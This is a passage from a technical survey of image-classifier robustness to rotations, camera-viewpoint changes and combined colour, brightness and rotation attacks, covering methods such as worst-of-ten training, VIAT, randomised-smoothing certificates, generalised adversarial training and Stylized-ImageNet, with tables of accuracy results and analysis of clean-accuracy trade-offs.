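The obvious remedy is to apply a random rotation and shift to every training image. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with a crude form of adversarial training. Each time they used an image, they applied ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran the network on all ten versions and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

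They also tried voting at test time, which needs no retraining. The network classifies several copies of the picture, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of its size, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent.

| Training | Clean | One random change | Grid search | Clean, with voting | Grid search, with voting |
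|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 | 73.19 | 40.21 |
| Random changes | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 | 72.44 | 44.46 |
| Worst of ten | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 | 74.92 | 56.45 |

Training on random changes lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised accuracy under the grid search by only 1.5. Worst-of-ten training raised accuracy under the grid search by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. Its clean score was 0.18 points, or 90 images, above the ordinary network's, a difference that could easily come from chance variation between training runs. With voting added, the gain under the grid search rose to 25 points, but clean accuracy fell one point below the ordinary network's.

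The ten-point loss is puzzling. The network trained on random changes was more accurate on altered images than on unaltered ones, and voting restored 6.5 points of its clean accuracy. It had evidently learned to recognise most of the objects, and did worse on upright, centred photographs because it had rarely seen them in training. But the worst-of-ten network also rarely saw them and lost no clean accuracy, a difference that Engstrom and colleagues don't explain. A bad training run is unlikely to be the cause, because a second network, trained on slightly larger random changes, scored almost the same (66.2%).

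Results on smaller images also suggest that the loss of clean accuracy is small. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-ten training lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 91.3% and raised accuracy under the grid search from 2.8% to 69.2%. Raghunathan and colleagues, who trained against similar changes, saw clean accuracy rise by 0.4 points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports gains in both clean accuracy and accuracy under the grid search for a related method on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers.

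The robustness can be narrow, however. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on random rotations and shifts with black edges, had 59.9% accuracy under a grid search over rotations and shifts that also left the edges black. When the search used the same angles and shifts but filled the edges with a mirror image of the picture, accuracy dropped to 40.6%.

### Rotation against pixel-bounded changes

Training against pixel-bounded changes gives little protection against rotation. A CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained this way scored 6.0% under the grid search, versus 2.8% for the ordinary one. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath and colleagues, 2021) argues that the two kinds conflict.

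The proof adapts the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which one feature agrees with the label with probability $p$ and many weak features each give slight evidence of the label. In the new version, the weak features of a $+1$ example tend to be slightly above or below zero in a fixed pattern, and the signs are reversed for a $-1$ example. A "rotation" moves the weak features around a circle, which shifts the pattern. Kamath and colleagues choose a pattern whose shifted versions differ from the original in at least three-eighths of positions. The best classifier for unrotated examples is then at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% accurate on rotated ones.

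The rest follows the original proof. A pixel-bounded attacker can make the weak features of a $+1$ example look exactly like those of a rotated $-1$ example, which gives the bound

$$\text{accuracy under pixel attack}\ge 1-\eta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{accuracy on rotated examples}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\eta.$$

If $p$ is 0.6, a classifier with 60% accuracy under pixel attack can label at most 60% of rotated examples correctly, while one with 50% accuracy under pixel attack could reach 75%. The same bound holds for unrotated examples in this problem, so the theorem shows nothing specific to rotation.

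Kamath and colleagues tested the conflict more directly by training networks on progressively wider ranges of random rotation, up to a half turn either way, and measuring how often predictions stayed the same under rotation and under pixel attack. As the training range widened, predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under pixel attack. Training against stronger pixel attacks had the opposite effect. They found this pattern on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, but did not test the full ImageNet.

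On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 trained only against pixel attacks had 79.6% clean accuracy, 32.5% accuracy on rotated images and about 45% under pixel attack. Adding rotations of up to 180 degrees to its training raised accuracy on rotated images to 53.9%, but lowered clean accuracy to 54.3% and accuracy under pixel attack to about 33%.

The conflict may be milder for small rotations. With rotations limited to 30 degrees, the pixel-trained network of Engstrom and colleagues scored 58.3% on randomly altered images, only 2.6 points below the ordinary network, although its clean accuracy was 12 points lower. Still, nobody seems to have achieved both kinds of robustness without some loss. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) finds that alternating between the two kinds of attack during training helps, but its best joint method falls short of specialised networks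 in all but one of its settings.

### Changes of camera position

Unlike rotating a flat photograph, walking around a chair reveals new parts of it, so no formula can compute the view of its back from the view of its front. ViewFool, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2022, therefore starts with many pictures of one object. It uses them to train a neural radiance field, a network that gives the colour and density of each point in space as seen from each direction. A program can then draw the object from any camera position by adding up the colours along each line of sight.

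ViewFool describes the camera's position with six numbers, three angles and three shifts. It starts with a normal distribution over these numbers, samples positions from it, renders the object from each and measures the classifier's loss. It then moves the distribution towards the positions with higher loss. A bonus for spread keeps the distribution from narrowing to a single position, where small rendering errors might matter too much.

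Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, turned this attack into a training method called VIAT. Its objective is

$$\min_{w}\sum_i \max_{q_i}\Big(\mathbb E_{v\sim q_i}\big[\ell(w;R_i(v),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(q_i)\Big),$$

where $R_i(v)$ is the picture of object $i$ from camera position $v$, $q_i$ is the distribution of positions and $H$ measures its spread. Adversarial training usually looks for a single worst image, but VIAT looks for a whole distribution of bad viewpoints.

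ViewFool was too slow for this because it took eight hours per object on one graphics processor. Ruan and colleagues replaced it with GMVFool, which combines several bell curves and so can cover separate groups of bad viewpoints. The extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), reports that the search takes about three minutes with faster rendering. After the first round of training, VIAT updates the viewpoints of only one object per class in each round. It also shares bad viewpoints among objects of the same class, because these turned out to be similar. For instance, the network misclassified most sofas from the same directions.

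Ruan and colleagues used 1,000 synthetic 3D models, ten from each of 100 ImageNet classes, and kept one per class for testing. They first trained networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs of those classes, then fine-tuned them for 60 passes, using 32 clean photographs for every adversarial rendering. The table shows accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

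| Training | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, GMVFool | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.60 | 8.98 | 92.88 | 29.10 |
| Random viewpoints | 85.82 | 33.52 | 92.78 | 67.34 |
| VIAT | 85.70 | 59.61 | 92.56 | 83.13 |

Clean accuracy barely changed. Of the 5,000 validation images in the 100 classes, the ResNet-50 classified five more correctly and the transformer sixteen fewer. Both differences could be due to chance. The effect on all 1,000 classes could be different, because there are more similar classes to confuse. The large share of clean photographs in the fine-tuning data probably helped preserve clean accuracy.

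The gains in robustness are harder to judge because they were measured on renderings of only 100 synthetic objects. Gains on real photographs were much smaller. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, the ResNet-50 improved from 35.9% to 37.4%. On videos of real objects, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras but only from 38.8% to 39.8% for chairs. VIAT may have taught the network about the appearance of synthetic objects as well as about viewpoint.

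Ruan and colleagues also built ImageNet-V+, a test set of 100,000 renderings from misleading viewpoints. The best of 40 existing models scored 29.4% on it, while two transformers trained with VIAT, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, scored 75.5% and 79.3%. This comparison favours VIAT, because its training had used 900 of the 1,000 synthetic objects shown in the renderings. BLIP-2, a model trained on images and text, gives a better indication of the set's difficulty because it had not been trained on these objects. Its largest version scored 77.4% on ordinary photographs of the 100 classes and 57.9% on ImageNet-V+.

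Later research has focused more on such general-purpose models. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) analyses how unstable they are when the viewpoint changes, and cites Omniview-Tuning, a method intended to make vision-language models less sensitive to these changes.

### What a certificate guarantees

A grid search can miss an angle that causes an error if it falls between two grid points, and a search over camera positions can miss far more. A certificate guarantees that, for one image and one kind of change, the classifier's answer stays the same for every setting within a stated range.

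The usual method, randomised smoothing, is close to the voting of Engstrom and colleagues. The smoothed classifier averages the network's output $f$ over random changes to the image,

$$G(x)=\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[f(T_\theta(x))\big],$$

and returns the class with the highest average. Suppose that the change is a horizontal shift and that the random shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attacker has already moved the picture by $\xi$ pixels, the classifier averages over the same bell curve, now centred on $\xi$. For a small $\xi$ the two curves overlap so much that the winning class can't change. With an average of at least $p_A$ for the winner and at most $p_B$ for the runner-up, the answer is safe for shifts of up to

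$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $\sigma=10$ pixels, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, that is 12.8 pixels. In practice a program estimates the averages from a finite number of random copies, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error.

A certificate covers only the change it was computed for, so an image certified for shifts may still be misclassified after a change of hue. It also does not guarantee that the predicted label is correct. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified over the whole range of the change.

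The certification argument works only if two changes in a row equal a single change of the same kind. Shifts satisfy this apart from effects at the edges, but rotations don't, because each rotation has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) solves this by calculating an upper limit on the estimation error. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general method. It trains a second network to imitate the change, adds random noise inside that network, and corrects the certified range for errors in the imitation, so it can certify changes that have no convenient formula.

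On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 44.6% of images against a range of zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation, for which none of the earlier methods in the comparison gave a certificate. For rotations within 10 degrees, it certified 65.6%, five points below TSS. When Hao and colleagues attacked their classifier and an ordinary network with rotations, the ordinary network scored 65.4%, close to their classifier's 68.4%. But they used gradient search, which may have missed many of the angles that would have fooled the ordinary network.

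Ruan and colleagues applied smoothing to the camera position to certify classifiers against changes of viewpoint. Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) raised the certified accuracy of ResNet-50 from 41% to 77% on their synthetic objects, for turns of roughly 3 to 18 degrees depending on the axis. Their smoothed classifier needs images of the object rendered from many nearby positions, so it requires a 3D model and can't certify a single photograph.

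### The clean accuracy of certified models

Smoothing can lower clean accuracy because the classifier classifies altered copies of the picture instead of the original. More random variation extends the range that a certificate can cover, but it makes the copies harder to recognise, and Hao and colleagues note that this may reduce clean accuracy. The voting experiment gives an idea of the loss on ImageNet. Voting over fairly small rotations and shifts lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 2.8 points, without providing a guarantee.

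Certified accuracy on ImageNet also puts an upper limit on the loss of clean accuracy. When the certified range includes the unaltered image, an image counts only if the smoothed classifier gets it right without an attack. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certified a ResNet-50 on 69% of ImageNet images against brightness changes of up to 40%. The model's clean accuracy must therefore be at least 69%, which is at most about seven points below the usual 76.1%, assuming that the test images were typical. In experiments by Li and colleagues, brightness changes of the same size reduced an ordinary ImageNet model's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

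The limit on clean loss is much looser for larger spatial changes. Korzh and colleagues certified 49% of images against shifts of up to 56 pixels, compared with 28% for TSS, but even the 49% result allows a clean loss of up to 27 points. Their method estimates part of its bound numerically, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate as well as on the theorem. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet images, while the worst-of-ten network of Engstrom and colleagues scored 61.1% in a grid search over the same angles. The networks differ, but the gap of about 30 points gives a rough idea of how much lower accuracy is when every angle needs a guarantee. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), which develops a method without random sampling, still describes precise verification against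 such changes as an open challenge.

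## Training against combined changes of colour, brightness and rotation

A photograph taken at dusk on a tilted phone differs from a daytime one in colour, brightness and angle at once. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack changes only hue and saturation, not brightness or angle.

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ImageNet network to withstand a combination of six image changes, including shifts in hue and saturation. Its clean accuracy is 60.0%, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It does clearly better than the ordinary network against several changes at once, but no better and usually worse against a single semantic change.

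### An attack built from six changes

The attacker may use the following settings on ImageNet, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Change | What it does | Permitted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | moves all colours by one angle round the colour wheel | any angle |
| Saturation | multiplies the colourfulness | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turns the picture about its centre | 10 degrees either way |
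| Brightness | adds one amount to every pixel value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Pixel noise | alters each pixel value separately | up to 4/255 |

A program applies the changes one after another, each to the result of the one before:

$$x'=A_{\pi(n)}\big(\cdots A_{\pi(2)}\big(A_{\pi(1)}(x;\delta_{\pi(1)});\delta_{\pi(2)}\big)\cdots;\delta_{\pi(n)}\big).$$

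Here $A_k$ is one kind of change, $\delta_k$ is its strength, and $\pi$ is the order of the changes. The attack searches for the strengths and order that maximise the network's loss.

The order of the changes matters even when they are simple. Raising a pixel value of 0.5 by 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.3 for contrast gives 0.91, while the reverse order gives 0.85. Order matters more with pixel noise, because an attacker who recolours the picture first can fit the noise to the recoloured version. Against an ImageNet network trained to resist pixel noise, changing the hue and then adding noise turned 72.3% of correct answers into errors, compared with 64.6% when the noise came first.

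### Choosing the strengths

For each change in turn, the program starts from a random strength and repeats the step

$$\delta_k\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta_k+\alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\delta_k}\Big).$$

This is projected gradient descent on a single setting instead of on every pixel value. The step size $\alpha_k$ is fixed, and "clip" keeps the strength within the permitted range. In the tests, Hsiung and colleagues used ten steps, each an eighth of the range, or 45 degrees for hue and 2.5 degrees for rotation.

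Steps this large make the search fast but coarse. It can try only a handful of hues from one starting point, and it tends to jump back and forth across a peak after passing it. On CIFAR-10, the hue attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 14.4% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Hosseini and Poovendran fooled VGG16 about as often with a single random hue. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that the search misses many hues that would fool the network, as gradient search missed many such angles in Engstrom and colleagues' rotation experiments. These tests therefore probably overestimate every network's robust accuracy under single changes.

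The search does better than a grid when there are many changes to combine. A grid with ten values for each of the five semantic changes would have 100,000 points per picture. On CIFAR-10, Hsiung and colleagues found that their search, restarted five times, fooled networks more often than a grid search with much less computation. Adjusting all the strengths at once fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 30.9% of correctly classified images, compared with 53.6% for adjusting them one by one.

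### Scheduling the order

Five changes can come in 120 orders and six in 720, too many to try on every picture. The program therefore keeps a square table of weights, in which $z_{ij}$ is the weight of change $j$ at position $i$, and every row and every column adds up to 1. With these weights it builds a blended picture, starting from the original:

$$x_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,A_j(x_{i-1};\delta_j),\qquad x_0=x.$$

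At each position, the program applies every change to the current picture and takes a weighted average of the results. It uses this blend only to adjust the weights. The blend varies smoothly with them, so the gradient of the loss shows which ones to raise. The program adds this gradient to the table and takes exponentials to keep the entries positive. It then rescales the rows and columns alternately, 20 times, so that each again adds up to 1. Finally, a standard matching algorithm turns the table into an order, with one change for each position.

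The program then searches for strengths again in the new order. It tries up to five orders per picture and stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. Scheduling makes the attack stronger than using a random order. With all five semantic changes, the ordinary ImageNet network scored 31.2% under random orders and 20.6% under scheduled ones.

### Generalised adversarial training

Generalised adversarial training (GAT) trains a network on pictures altered by this composite attack. The attack applies all six changes to every training picture, with seven search steps for each. It continues even after the network misclassifies the picture, because otherwise the later changes would rarely be used in training. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues shuffled the order of the changes for each batch instead of scheduling it. On CIFAR-10, scheduling had raised the training time from 16 to 28 hours and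 produced networks of similar robustness.

Hsiung and colleagues trained their ImageNet network by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 that already resisted pixel noise. The ImageNet command in their released code, *Composite-Adv*, also resumes from a saved network. The fine-tuning ran for 100 passes through ImageNet, about as long as training an ordinary ResNet-50 from random weights, and took three days on 64 graphics processors. They found training from scratch unstable, and on CIFAR-10 their fine-tuned networks had higher clean accuracy than most of those trained from scratch.

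GAT's training loss never includes the unaltered picture. The GAT paper also tests TRADES, which does include it, but on CIFAR-10 the resulting ResNet-50 scored only 40.4% under the five semantic changes, compared with 66.0% for the version above.

To test whether searching for bad settings works better than choosing them at random, Hsiung and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images with random settings in random orders, then trained a network on them against pixel noise. The best such network had 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 47.5% under the five changes. GAT, with the same architecture, reached 83.4% and 67.8%. The search appears to have raised robust accuracy by 20 points and lowered clean accuracy by two. Worst-of-ten training similarly beat random rotations on ImageNet. However, the researchers generated the random images in advance, so the comparison network may have seen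 the same altered copies repeatedly. Fresh random settings in every pass might have narrowed the gap.

### One change at a time

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for three ResNet-50 networks. The middle one had adversarial training against pixel noise only.

| Test | Ordinary | Pixel-trained | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| Saturation | 72.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
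| Rotation | 68.2 | 51.0 | 56.5 |
| Brightness | 69.2 | 53.6 | 57.7 |
| Contrast | 71.8 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| Pixel noise | 0.0 | 28.9 | 20.9 |

The row for pixel noise uses AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks. Pixel noise is the only single change against which GAT clearly beats the ordinary network. Against saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, the ordinary network leads by 11.5 to 14.4 points. The results on hue are too close to separate the two, since repeated tests of the GAT network varied by about 2.5 points.

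GAT removes most of the accuracy loss that these changes cause. Rotation lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.9 points and the GAT network's by 3.5, while contrast changes lower them by 4.3 and 1.9. But the GAT network is 16.1 points less accurate on unchanged images, and these changes are too mild to lower the ordinary network's accuracy by that much. Even if rotation did not lower its accuracy, the GAT network would score 60.0%, still eight points below the ordinary network on rotated images.

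Hue changes reduce accuracy far more than the other semantic changes, but some of the errors may not reflect a weakness in the networks. The attacker can choose any angle on the colour wheel, which can make one class look like another, and Hsiung and colleagues do not report checking whether people would still give the images their original labels. GAT may also lose some clean accuracy because the networks it trains stop using hue to tell classes apart.

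### How the choice of metric reverses the verdict

The results of the same tests look very different when measured by attack success rate, the percentage of initially correct answers that each attack turned into errors.

| Attack | Ordinary | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 34.3 | 17.7 |
| Saturation | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Rotation | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Brightness | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Contrast | 5.9 | 3.3 |

GAT has the best score on this measure in every row. Out of every 1,000 photographs, the ordinary network labels 761 correctly before the rotation attack, and the attack makes it mislabel 93 of those (12.2%), leaving 668. The GAT network starts with 600 and loses 41 (6.8%), leaving 559. It ends up with 109 fewer correct answers than the ordinary network, even though the attack is little more than half as likely to overturn each of its initially correct answers.

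In general, if $c$ is clean accuracy and $s$ the attack success rate,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=c\,(1-s).$$

The GAT network therefore has the higher robust accuracy only if

$$\frac{1-s_{\text{GAT}}}{1-s_{\text{ordinary}}}>\frac{76.1}{60.0}\approx1.27.$$

The robustly trained network has to keep a share of its correct answers at least 1.27 times the share the ordinary network keeps. If an attack fools the ordinary network less than 21% of the time, the robustly trained network would fall short even if the attack never fooled it. The saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast attacks all fall below that threshold.

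The accuracies that Hsiung and colleagues report for rotation, 68.2% and 56.5%, are slightly higher than the 66.8% and 55.9% that the formula gives. The likely reason, which Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, is that networks classify some images correctly only after they are altered. These images raise the accuracy under attack but don't affect the success rate. In their tests of 36 models against 19 kinds of alteration, estimating the success rate from the accuracies before and after alteration gave a figure 3.1 points too low on average.

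A strict worst-case test would not credit those images, because the attacker could leave them unchanged. For hue, the formula gives 50.0% for the ordinary network and 49.4% for GAT, so GAT's lead of 0.1 points becomes a deficit of 0.6. Both differences are too small to be meaningful, but a reader who saw only the attack success rates, 34.3% for the ordinary network and 17.7% for GAT, would think that GAT had made the network about half as vulnerable to hue changes.

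### Several changes together

The balance shifts as the attacker adds changes. The robust accuracies below come from the paper's tables, and the attack success rates come from a chart that Hsiung and colleagues use to introduce GAT at the front of the conference version. Each row adds one change to the row above, and all figures are percentages.

| Changes | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, GAT | Success rate, ordinary | Success rate, GAT |
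|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9 | 51.0 | 34.3 | 17.7 |
| + saturation | 45.8 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 19.8 |
| + rotation | 33.4 | 44.5 | 56.2 | 25.8 |
| + brightness | 25.8 | 42.2 | 66.2 | 29.6 |
| + contrast | 21.1 | 38.9 | 72.9 | 34.6 |
| + pixel noise | 0.0 | 11.8 | 100.0 | 80.3 |

In the chart, GAT is well ahead from the first attack. In robust accuracy, its lead is negligible for hue and small for hue with saturation, and only becomes clear when rotation joins them. By then the ordinary network has lost more than half of its clean accuracy, while GAT has lost about a quarter. With five changes, GAT leads by nearly 18 points. (A second table in the paper puts the ordinary network at 20.6% instead of 21.1%, which makes the lead 18.3 points.)

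The size of GAT's advantage also depends on the baseline. Hsiung and colleagues describe gains of 28 to 37 points against combined semantic changes on ImageNet, but the comparison is with networks trained against pixel noise, which do worse than the ordinary network. The pixel-trained ResNet-50 scores 9.0% under the five changes. Its lower clean accuracy isn't the only reason, because attacks using any single semantic change also succeed more often against it than against the ordinary network. GAT gains 12 points over the ordinary network under random orders and 18 under scheduled ones.

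All of these tests use the same changes, within the same limits, as GAT's training. Work by Zimmerli and colleagues gives one reason to doubt that such robustness extends much further. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures overlaid with coloured geometric patterns, and the networks were robust to patterns with new shapes but not new colours. The GAT group also runs *CARBEN*, an online demonstration of the composite attack, with a leaderboard, which lets others test their own networks against it.

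### The share of attacked images at which GAT pays off

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the pictures that a classifier receives are under attack and the rest are unaltered. If $r$ is accuracy under the attack, overall accuracy is $(1-q)\,c+q\,r$. Setting the two networks' overall accuracies equal gives the break-even share

$$q^*=\frac{76.1-60.0}{(76.1-60.0)+(r_{\text{GAT}}-r_{\text{ordinary}})}.$$

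For five scheduled semantic changes, the break-even share is $16.1/(16.1+18.3)$, or 47%. GAT is the better choice only if more than this share of pictures are under a strong, combined attack computed for the network in use. Allowing for variation between repeated tests, the break-even share lies between about 44% and 50%.

| Attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| Hue | 99% |
| Hue and saturation | 87% |
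| Hue, saturation and rotation | 59% |
| Five semantic changes, random order | 57% |
| Five semantic changes, scheduled order | 47% |
| All six changes, scheduled order | 58% |
| Pixel noise alone | 44% |
| Saturation, rotation, brightness or contrast alone | none |

Few uses of an ImageNet classifier would come close to these shares. Photos are often taken at dusk or with a tilted phone, but these changes aren't chosen to be the combination that a particular network handles worst. In everyday use, most altered pictures would probably resemble those with mild single changes, on which the ordinary network does better whatever the share of altered pictures.

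The calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on an attacked picture were ten times as serious as one on an unaltered picture, as it might be for a filter that people are trying to evade, the break-even share for the five semantic changes would drop to about 8%. For somebody who already needs protection against pixel noise, the relevant comparison is with the pixel-trained network. GAT is 2.4 points less accurate than that network on clean pictures but 29.9 points more accurate under the five semantic changes, so it makes fewer mistakes overall once 7% of pictures are under such an attack. Against pixel noise alone, GAT is eight points less accurate.

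GAT's trade-off is much better on simpler images. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls from 95.2% to 82.3% and accuracy under the five changes rises from 44.2% to 66.0%, which gives a break-even share of 37%. On photographs of house numbers, a wider network loses only two points of clean accuracy (95.4% to 93.4%) and gains 14 points under attack, which gives a break-even share of 12%. House numbers come in many colours, so a network can ignore hue while losing little accuracy.

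Using a larger ordinary network may also improve robustness. Among the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an attack success rate 13.4 points lower on average. The average covers six kinds of alteration, one of which was random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness. But the models also differed in design and training data, and none of the alterations was optimised against a particular model, so the result is weak evidence of how larger models would fare against a composite attack.

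### How much of the loss comes from pixel noise

GAT trains against semantic changes and pixel noise together, and the noise may account for most of the lost clean accuracy. The pixel-trained network is already 13.7 points below the ordinary one, and GAT is only a further 2.4 points lower. Starting from an ordinary ResNet-50 and training it against the five semantic changes alone would test this, but Hsiung and colleagues report no such network for ImageNet. If one kept 73% clean accuracy and matched GAT's 38.9% under the five changes, its break-even share would be about 14% instead of 47%.

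Later results on small images support this suspicion. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) compared several ways of training against pixel noise and colour changes together. One of their tests used ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, and included ACE, an attack that shifts the colours of the whole picture. A method called RAMP had the best accuracy under pixel noise, 25.5%, but only 2.9% under ACE and 51.3% on clean images. Averaging the losses from all the attacks gave 7.3% under pixel noise, 30.3% under ACE and 73.5% on clean images. The network that resisted colour changes better was also more accurate on clean images. However, the two methods differ in other ways, and Xie and colleagues give no figure for an ordinary ResNet-34, so it is unclear how much clean accuracy either method lost.

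Xie and colleagues also give an argument for why the two kinds of robustness conflict. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. A small pixel attack can raise the loss in proportion to the length of $g$, whereas a small colour change can raise it only through the part of $g$ that lies along the colour directions. To classify at all, a network must respond to some useful direction $u$, which they express as a minimum response $\langle g,u\rangle\ge C$.

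A two-dimensional example shows the conflict. Suppose the first dimension is a colour direction, with $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $C=1$. The shortest gradient that meets the requirement is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, with length 1, but its first component makes the network sensitive to colour changes. Removing that sensitivity requires a first component of zero. The shortest gradient is then $(0,\,1.25)$, which makes the network 25% more sensitive to pixel noise.

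The argument applies only if colour helps identify the class, since a $u$ with no colour component would cause no conflict. It also covers only very small changes, while the hue attack can rotate hue by up to 180°. It concerns the conflict between two kinds of robustness, so it does not quantify how much either reduces clean accuracy.

Xie and colleagues' own method, TaFD, tries to avoid the conflict by using separate parts of the network for the two kinds of attack. A small classifier first predicts the type of attack from the image's spatial frequencies, because pixel noise alters fine detail while recolouring alters broad areas. The network then processes the image with one of six sets of filters. On CIFAR-100, TaFD's accuracy was 13.6% under pixel noise, 37.4% under ACE and 76.9% on clean images, all higher than with averaging the losses.

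Xie and colleagues did not test on ImageNet, and the gains may not carry over to it. Under their version of the hue and saturation attack, the ResNet-34 with TaFD scored 68.7% on CIFAR-10 and 33.4% on CIFAR-100. On the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, with images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, it scored 3.2%, slightly less than a network trained on the averaged losses.

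## Training on clean and altered images together

Generalised adversarial training, which lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by sixteen points, computes its loss only on altered images. Several other methods train on both clean and altered images. Some of them raise clean accuracy above the ordinary baseline and also improve accuracy on corrupted or stylised images, so they seem to avoid the trade-off. But most of the evidence comes from average-case tests, and the improved networks often used several times as much computation as their baselines.

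### Stylized-ImageNet

Ordinary classifiers rely heavily on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) showed this with 1,280 pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 only 22.1%. Researchers call this percentage shape bias.

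To make texture useless as a cue, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. They redrew every ImageNet picture once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The method they used, adaptive instance normalisation, first passes the photograph and the painting through a trained network. This turns each picture into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. The method then gives each of the photograph's maps $z_k$ the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the painting's:

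$$\hat z_k=\sigma_k^{\text{painting}}\cdot\frac{z_k-\mu_k^{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_k^{\text{photo}}}+\mu_k^{\text{painting}}.$$

A second network turns the adjusted maps back into a picture. High and low values keep their positions within each map, which tends to preserve the object's outline. The overall strength and variability of each pattern, which largely determine texture, come from the painting.

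Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of a picture, to confirm that little useful texture remained in the stylised pictures. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary pictures, but for only 10.0% of stylised pictures when trained and tested on them. A full ResNet-50 trained and tested on stylised pictures reached 79.0%.

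The table compares four ways of training a ResNet-50, with all figures in percent. Mean corruption error is the summary score for ImageNet-C, and lower is better. Geirhos and colleagues report shape bias only for the first two networks.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13 | 76.7 | 22 |
| Stylised | 60.18 | 77.3 | 81 |
| Both | 74.59 | 69.3 | – |
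| Both, then ordinary | 76.72 | 73.8 | – |

Training on stylised pictures alone nearly quadrupled shape bias, but it lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and did not reduce corruption error. The network was more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on images altered by brightness changes, JPEG compression or most kinds of blur. A strong shape bias is therefore not enough to make a network robust to corruption.

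Training on clean and altered images together lowered corruption error by 7.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning on clean images then raised clean accuracy to 0.6 points above the baseline, but undid more than half of the improvement in corruption error.

The 0.6-point gain, or 295 images, may also come from longer training. The network started from weights already trained on ImageNet, then had 45 passes through the combined dataset and 60 more through the ordinary one, while the baseline had no extra training. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on ordinary and stylised pictures. Its clean accuracy was 72.8%, 3.3 points below their ordinary network's, but its corruption error was 73.3, compared with 80.6 for the ordinary network.

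*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends stylised training to networks that label every pixel of a street scene, including the transformer SegFormer. Every network trained on stylised pictures had a higher shape bias than the same network trained on ordinary ones. The increase exceeded 30 points for a convolutional network trained only on stylised pictures.

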